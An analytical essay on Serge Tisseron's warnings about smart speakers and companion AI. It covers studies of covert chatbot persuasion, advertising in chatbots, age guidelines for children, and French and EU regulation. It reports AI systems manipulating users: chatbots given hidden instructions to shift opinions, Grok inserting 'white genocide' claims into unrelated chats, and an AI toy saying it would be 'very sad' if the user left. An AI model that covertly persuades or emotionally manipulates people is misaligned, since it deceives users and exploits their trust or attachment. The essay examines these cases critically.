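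Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. If one treats the question as a vote, that is about 1 percentage point, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so there may have been no effect. The one open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the covert effect grew over time.

One reason is that basic income hardly ever came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the argument. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but 40% still never saw it. Lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation, though. Even if the entire effect came from the other 60%, it would be about 0.06 standard deviations for them, only a sixth of the open conversation's effect. An aside in an answer about household budgets probably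 just isn't very persuasive.

Hidden instructions can work when people do discuss the subject. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk about social media with a chatbot, which was instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Those participants' views shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The book experiment fits this pattern, since the readers had come to choose a book and the chatbot didn't have to bring up the subject. The same is true of a smart speaker when someone asks it for a pizza.

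This suggests that Tisseron was right to worry about influence but somewhat wrong about where it lies. A maker has the most power over people when they ask its machine for help with a decision, and much less when it tries to slip opinions into talk about other things. It could make the machine bring up a subject unprompted, but users might notice. The chatbot Grok did this conspicuously in May 2025, when it inserted claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that this would be easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers.

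Neither persuasion study tested smart speakers or shopping. Participants in the eight-week trial could speak to their chatbot hands-free, but the trial compared covert with open persuasion, not speech with typing. Twelve weeks is short compared with the years someone may keep a speaker at home, and registered voters are all adults. A lonely person who asks the machine's opinion every evening would give it far more chances to persuade them than the average participant did.

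### An economy of attachment

Tisseron contrasts social networks, which depend on users' attention, with talking machines, which depend on their attachment. In an introduction in Élucid, Ottavi has since described this reliance on attachment as an "attachment economy", opened by AI and based on extreme personalisation of what companies offer. In the attention economy, companies compete for people's time and sell it to advertisers.

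The smart speaker business of 2020 doesn't fit this very well. As the CNIL describes it, Siri helped Apple sell phones, Alexa brought customers to Amazon's shop, and Google Assistant added to the profiles that advertisers pay for. None of the three companies charged for companionship, though the CNIL says designers tried to make the assistants into partners and companions by giving them human names, jokes and a personality, so that people would use them more.

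Alexa's recommendations apparently did not earn Amazon much. The Conversation describes the changes Amazon made in March 2025 as partly an attempt to make its speakers profitable, more than ten years after the first Echo. If owners had been willing to buy whatever Alexa recommended, the speakers would presumably have become profitable sooner.

Salvi and colleagues note that language models are expensive to train and run, and that their use is growing faster than the revenue from them, which makes advertising in chatbots attractive to companies. Major companies are experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations, although they earlier called advertising in chats "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". Between 30 and 45% of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products, and about 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025.

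This looks more like an extension of the attention economy than its replacement. Advertisers still pay for a chance to influence a purchase, but the advertisement now comes from something that people treat as an adviser. Tisseron's new term would better suit a company that sells companionship by subscription, because its customers pay to keep the relationship. For the large makers, his older prediction that they would prefer a companion that also sells products seems more accurate. He added in the Paris Diderot interview that customers could refuse to buy such machines and so push manufacturers to design ones that bring people together.

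## What did Tisseron want parents and governments to do?

Tisseron's most definite advice was about small children, who live with whatever machines their parents bring home. On the 2020 podcast he said that smart speakers were not for children under three and, he thought, not for children under six either. He explained that the book applies his 3-6-9-12 guidelines to the different kinds of talking machine.

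Tisseron (2022), in *Apprivoiser les écrans et grandir*, writes that he devised the guidelines in 2008 to answer the most pressing questions of parents and teachers. A French association of paediatricians recommends them, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La règle du 3-6-9-12*. The numbers are ages, and the advice changes at each one. This is how Tisseron's association, 3-6-9-12 (2025), words it on a flyer for parents:

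| Age | What the child needs | Advice to parents |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 | To discover their senses and find their bearings, with a parent | Play, talk, stop the screens |
| 3 to 6 | To discover what their senses and hands can do | Set a time for screens and talk about them as a family |
| 6 to 9 | To discover the rules of social life | Create and play with screens, explain the internet |
| 9 to 12 | To explore the complexity of the world | Teach them to protect themselves and their exchanges |
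| Over 12 | To break away, more and more, from family reference points | Don't spy on them, set family rules, stay available |

The paediatricians advise parents to avoid television as far as possible before three, even channels made for babies. After that, children may watch for a period an adult has set beforehand, but not in their bedroom. The paediatricians also advise against giving children their own games console before six. Tisseron would rather keep speakers away from children until six, so he was stricter about speakers than about television.

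On the podcast he did not go beyond that age. His advice for ages nine to twelve applies easily to speakers, because children who talk to one also need to know where their words go. His advice for teenagers is harder to follow, because a speaker keeps a history of requests and a parent who holds the account can spy on a fourteen-year-old without trying.

### Why four and a half?

Tisseron defended the age limit by saying that theory of mind, the understanding that other people's beliefs, wishes and knowledge may differ from one's own, appears only at around four and a half. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the standard test in 1983. A boy puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, his mother moves it to another, and the experimenter asks the child being tested where the boy will look when he comes back. Most three-year-olds point to where the chocolate really is, while older children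 realise that the boy doesn't know it has moved.

Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson combined 178 studies of this kind in 2001. Children gave the right answer about half the time at three years and eight months, and more often as they got older. The change is gradual, so most children pass by about four and a half. Some experiments that recorded where babies look have suggested a much earlier form of the ability, but other laboratories have had trouble reproducing the results.

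Tisseron didn't explain how this applies to smart speakers. Presumably he meant that children who can't yet imagine what someone else knows or wants won't wonder who is listening, or why the machine suggests one thing rather than another. That seems right, but the chocolate test is about a person in the room, whereas a child with a speaker has to understand that a distant company made it and wants something from the family, which is probably harder. A task force of the American Psychological Association concluded in 2004 that children under about seven or eight don't recognise that advertisements are meant to persuade them. If that is the ability that matters, Tisseron's limit of six is too low.

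### Are speakers worse than screens?

An advertising campaign provoked Tisseron. He said Amazon was telling American parents that, since experts had convinced them screens were harmful, they should buy their children a smart speaker instead. He presented this as a quotation but did not say when or where it was published, and the wording rests on his account alone. He also described one of the first three advertisements for Alexa, in which children spend the day alone with the speaker and their father appears at bedtime.

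Amazon has also advertised the opposite. Morelle (2026), in *Comment l’installation d’une enceinte connectée au sein d’un foyer familial*, describes a 2018 Echo Dot commercial in which a mother can hardly get her son to talk. When he comes home from school, she has the speaker play Julien Clerc's "Fais-moi une place" ("Make room for me"), and her son helps her cook dinner.

Tisseron called the campaign against screens terribly misleading. In April's transcript he said that speakers are even more dangerous for young children than screens, because they collect a lot of data without the children understanding what is at stake. He thought the worst case was a programme on a screen that invites a child to talk to a speaker, which turns the child into an interface between two machines.

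Tisseron's concern about data was well founded, as the American case over children's Alexa recordings later showed. But tablets also collect data, so on this count a speaker is worse than an old television, though not necessarily worse than the screens most children use now.

Speakers may share some of the other harms of screens, but not all of them. In an interview about screens for FRM, a French foundation for medical research, Tisseron began with blue light, which he said damages the retina and reaches it more easily in young children. Speakers don't have this effect. Lost time is a more serious worry, since a toddler in front of a screen isn't playing or talking with anyone. A speaker could also take up that time, although it at least responds to the child.

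One experiment suggests that the answers can be useful. Ying Xu and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 117 children aged three to six to hear a story from an adult or from a conversational agent, the kind of software that runs on a smart speaker. For half the children in each group, the reader stopped to ask questions and responded to what they said. The agent's questions improved the children's understanding of the story much as the adult's did. But researchers had designed this agent to teach, and a single story is little evidence of how a commercial speaker affects a child who has it for company all day.

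Recent AI toys come closer to what Tisseron feared. According to the technology site Aruco, an investigation by the American consumer group PIRG found security flaws, missing safeguards and risks of dependence. One toy introduced itself as a friend and companion and said it would be "very sad" if the user left. The remark is manipulative whoever hears it, but PIRG examined only the toys, so its findings don't show how they affect the children who own them.

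Tisseron's advice is easy to accept for children under three, because a toddler loses very little by going without a smart speaker. For five-year-olds, there is little evidence that a ban is better than occasional use with a parent in the room.

### Cars in 1920

Tisseron also wanted to change how companies build and sell the machines. He wanted buyers to be informed about data, and he wanted parents to watch for a special relationship forming between child and machine as the technology improves.

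Tisseron also wanted to warn the public that most of these machines had female voices. Devillers had just remarked that 80% of coders were men, and that they had made machines that speak like women. Neither explained the risk, perhaps because it seemed obvious. UNESCO's *I'd Blush If I Could* had argued the year before that assistants that speak in women's voices and obey every order reinforce the idea that women should be obliging.

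Tisseron had been more specific about design in his 2018 piece for *Le Temps*. He wanted laws to protect privacy and free choice, and technical measures to remind users of a machine's limits and make it easier to switch off. He also wanted children to learn to program, build and dismantle robots from primary school. By these standards, the line about Paul's coat in the CNIL's weather forecast is a design fault, because it makes the assistant seem to care about him instead of reminding him that it doesn't.

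It was Devillers who called for ethics charters for manufacturers. She said that no law regulated these systems or provided for audits, and that writing laws for everything wouldn't be easy. She also wanted companies to explain what their machines could do, where the data went and who made money from them.

Tisseron wanted more than charters. He said that robotics in 2020 was where cars had been in 1920, when nobody worried about cabin safety or engine power. In a note added to the transcript, he wrote that the state had abandoned car-making to the manufacturers for fifty years and should not do the same with robots. The dates roughly fit, since the US Congress passed its main law on vehicle safety standards in 1966 and France began to require front seat belts outside towns in 1973.

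The comparison with cars is apt in that careful drivers still died because of how manufacturers had built their cars, and a well-informed owner likewise can't change what a voice assistant says or where it sends a recording. The comparison helps less in deciding what the rules should require. Engineers can drive a car into a wall and measure the damage, and by the 1960s governments had decades of deaths to count. No similar test shows when people have become too familiar with a voice assistant. Tisseron sensibly wanted the state to act before the damage became obvious, but lawmakers in 2020 would have had to guess which features to restrict.

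Tisseron gave smartphones as a recent example of acting too late. He said people came up to him at talks and complained that he should have told them sooner not to give a child one.

### Who should protect people?

The podcast guests disagreed about who should act, and when. Ysens de France, the lawyer, thought the law could not deal with a technology it didn't yet cover or define well. She saw ethics as a stopgap while people learned what the machines could do by experimenting with them. Devillers put her hopes in the new international partnership on AI, whose expert groups were to start work the next morning.

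This irritated Tisseron, who said people had too often heard that they could sleep soundly because experts were thinking about the problem. He didn't oppose legislation, but he saw no need to wait for years of international meetings before telling parents that smart speakers were unsuitable for small children. His own institute was already campaigning on the subject.

Devillers replied that she didn't want a state that used rules and experts to decide for everyone, but she wouldn't leave the job to parents either. She said everyone had to respond to what she called a jungle. She wanted plays about robots, and places where artists would work with robots and the public could see what the machines were. Tisseron said this was called public debate and that he was already helping to organise it, but Devillers insisted it was more than that.

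She was right that parents can't do much alone, since they can keep a speaker out of a child's bedroom but can't inspect the company's servers. But it is hard to see who would be answerable if everyone were responsible, and a play about robots wouldn't have stopped Amazon from keeping children's recordings.

Devillers thought Tisseron's language frightened people, but an earlier critic, the Grenoble activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre, had accused him of soothing them. Its pamphlet *Serge Tisseron, commis voyageur de l’industrie numérique* ("travelling salesman of the digital industry") is dated 4 December 2013, years before the book, when Tisseron was about to give a talk on video games in Grenoble. The pamphlet argues that advice on "taming" screens soothes parents who would do better to refuse screens, and it tells readers to unplug.

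Its best evidence is Tisseron's own early writing. In a 2001 article on video games, he predicted that people would have to treat computers and robots sometimes as equivalents of human beings and sometimes as inert mechanisms. He thought children might learn this from their toys faster than adults would, and that it would be "catastrophic" if parents or teachers stopped them. A year later he told parents that it was a mistake to keep a baby from playing with the remote control. These views seem odd beside his advice to keep speakers away from five-year-olds. But he had changed his mind about babies and television well before the pamphlet appeared, and published a book on the dangers of television for babies in 2008.

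The activists offer no evidence that the industry paid him. Tisseron's *Déclaration de liens et conflits d'intérêts* lists his interests in the subject of children and screens from September 2020 to September 2025. They include royalties from his books, 25 paid talks for public bodies and non-profit organisations, and three talks for the staff of companies, of which only Oracle is a technology firm. He owns no shares in digital, educational or medical companies. The declaration starts seven years after the pamphlet, so it can't refute it. But one talk to Oracle's staff is little reason to call him a salesman, and his royalties, if anything, give him a reason to keep parents worried.

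### The rules that followed

On the podcast, Devillers spoke approvingly of a Californian law that, as she described it, requires designers to make clear whether a user is dealing with a machine or a human. She said people were pushing for the same in Europe. Article 50 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires companies to design systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the duty's start date.

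This rule would reassure someone who fears that people will mistake machines for humans. But it does little about the familiarity that worried Tisseron, since the people who came to prefer a chatbot in Shi and colleagues' experiment already knew what it was. The rule may not even matter for smart speakers, since few adults need to be told that the device is not a person.

Article 5 of the same law is closer to what he wanted. It prohibits AI systems that distort people's behaviour through manipulation or deception, or by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A voice assistant that ordered a pizza from a merchant who had paid to get the order would not cause enough harm to be prohibited.

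The French commission on generative AI and vulnerabilities has proposed rules closer to Tisseron's. The government requested the commission in February 2026. Its nine members, including two professors of psychiatry as co-chairs, held 55 hearings and delivered their report to President Macron on 10 November. According to *L'IA vous flatte pour monétiser votre cerveau, selon un psychiatre* (2026), an AFP story in Blick, they warn of emotional dependence on systems that present themselves like human partners and flatter their users, sometimes untruthfully. Raphaël Gaillard, one of the co-chairs, told AFP that such a system is always available and has no purpose except to keep people online.

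The commission makes 18 recommendations, none of which is law yet. One is to strictly limit excessive flattery and anthropomorphism from the design stage, so that companies can't exploit users' psychological weaknesses for profit. Another would require a risk assessment before companies could sell generative AI to the general public, as Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026) reports. Tisseron's comparison with cars implied this sort of control. The commission also wants independent evaluations after release, strong protection in any system that minors can use, and access for approved researchers to data on how companies train and profit from their models. The full report, on the Élysée's site, has a section on AI toys.

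Tisseron was not a member of the commission, and the resemblance doesn't prove that he influenced it, since many people were worried about attachment to chatbots by 2026. The commission also differs from him on responsibility. In *Protéger sans empêcher*, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, which set up the commission, explains that the commission's members didn't want the burden of protection to fall on users or those around them. Tisseron had also asked the state to act, but much of his advice in 2020 was for parents.

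He has since put more of the blame on designers. *At Ludoviales, Serge Tisseron warns* (Fourcaud, 2026) quotes him from a talk in March on a "deceptive anthropomorphism" that designers create to keep people hooked. In the same talk, he said that people must learn to treat AI as colleagues rather than tools, which is nearly the reverse of his 2018 title. He argued that AI makes too many mistakes for people to rely on it as a tool, and that they would check a colleague's work more critically. Perhaps they would, but colleagues belong to the circle of relations he had warned against letting these machines into.

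In 2018 and 2020 Tisseron assumed that private companies would build the machines within limits set by the state. In September 2026 Ottavi reports in Élucid that he calls for AI to be treated as a common good. This sounds more ambitious, since the term is usually used for things like water that people think a society should govern together. Ottavi doesn't say whether Tisseron's proposal would mean publicly owned AI or only tighter control of the companies that make it.
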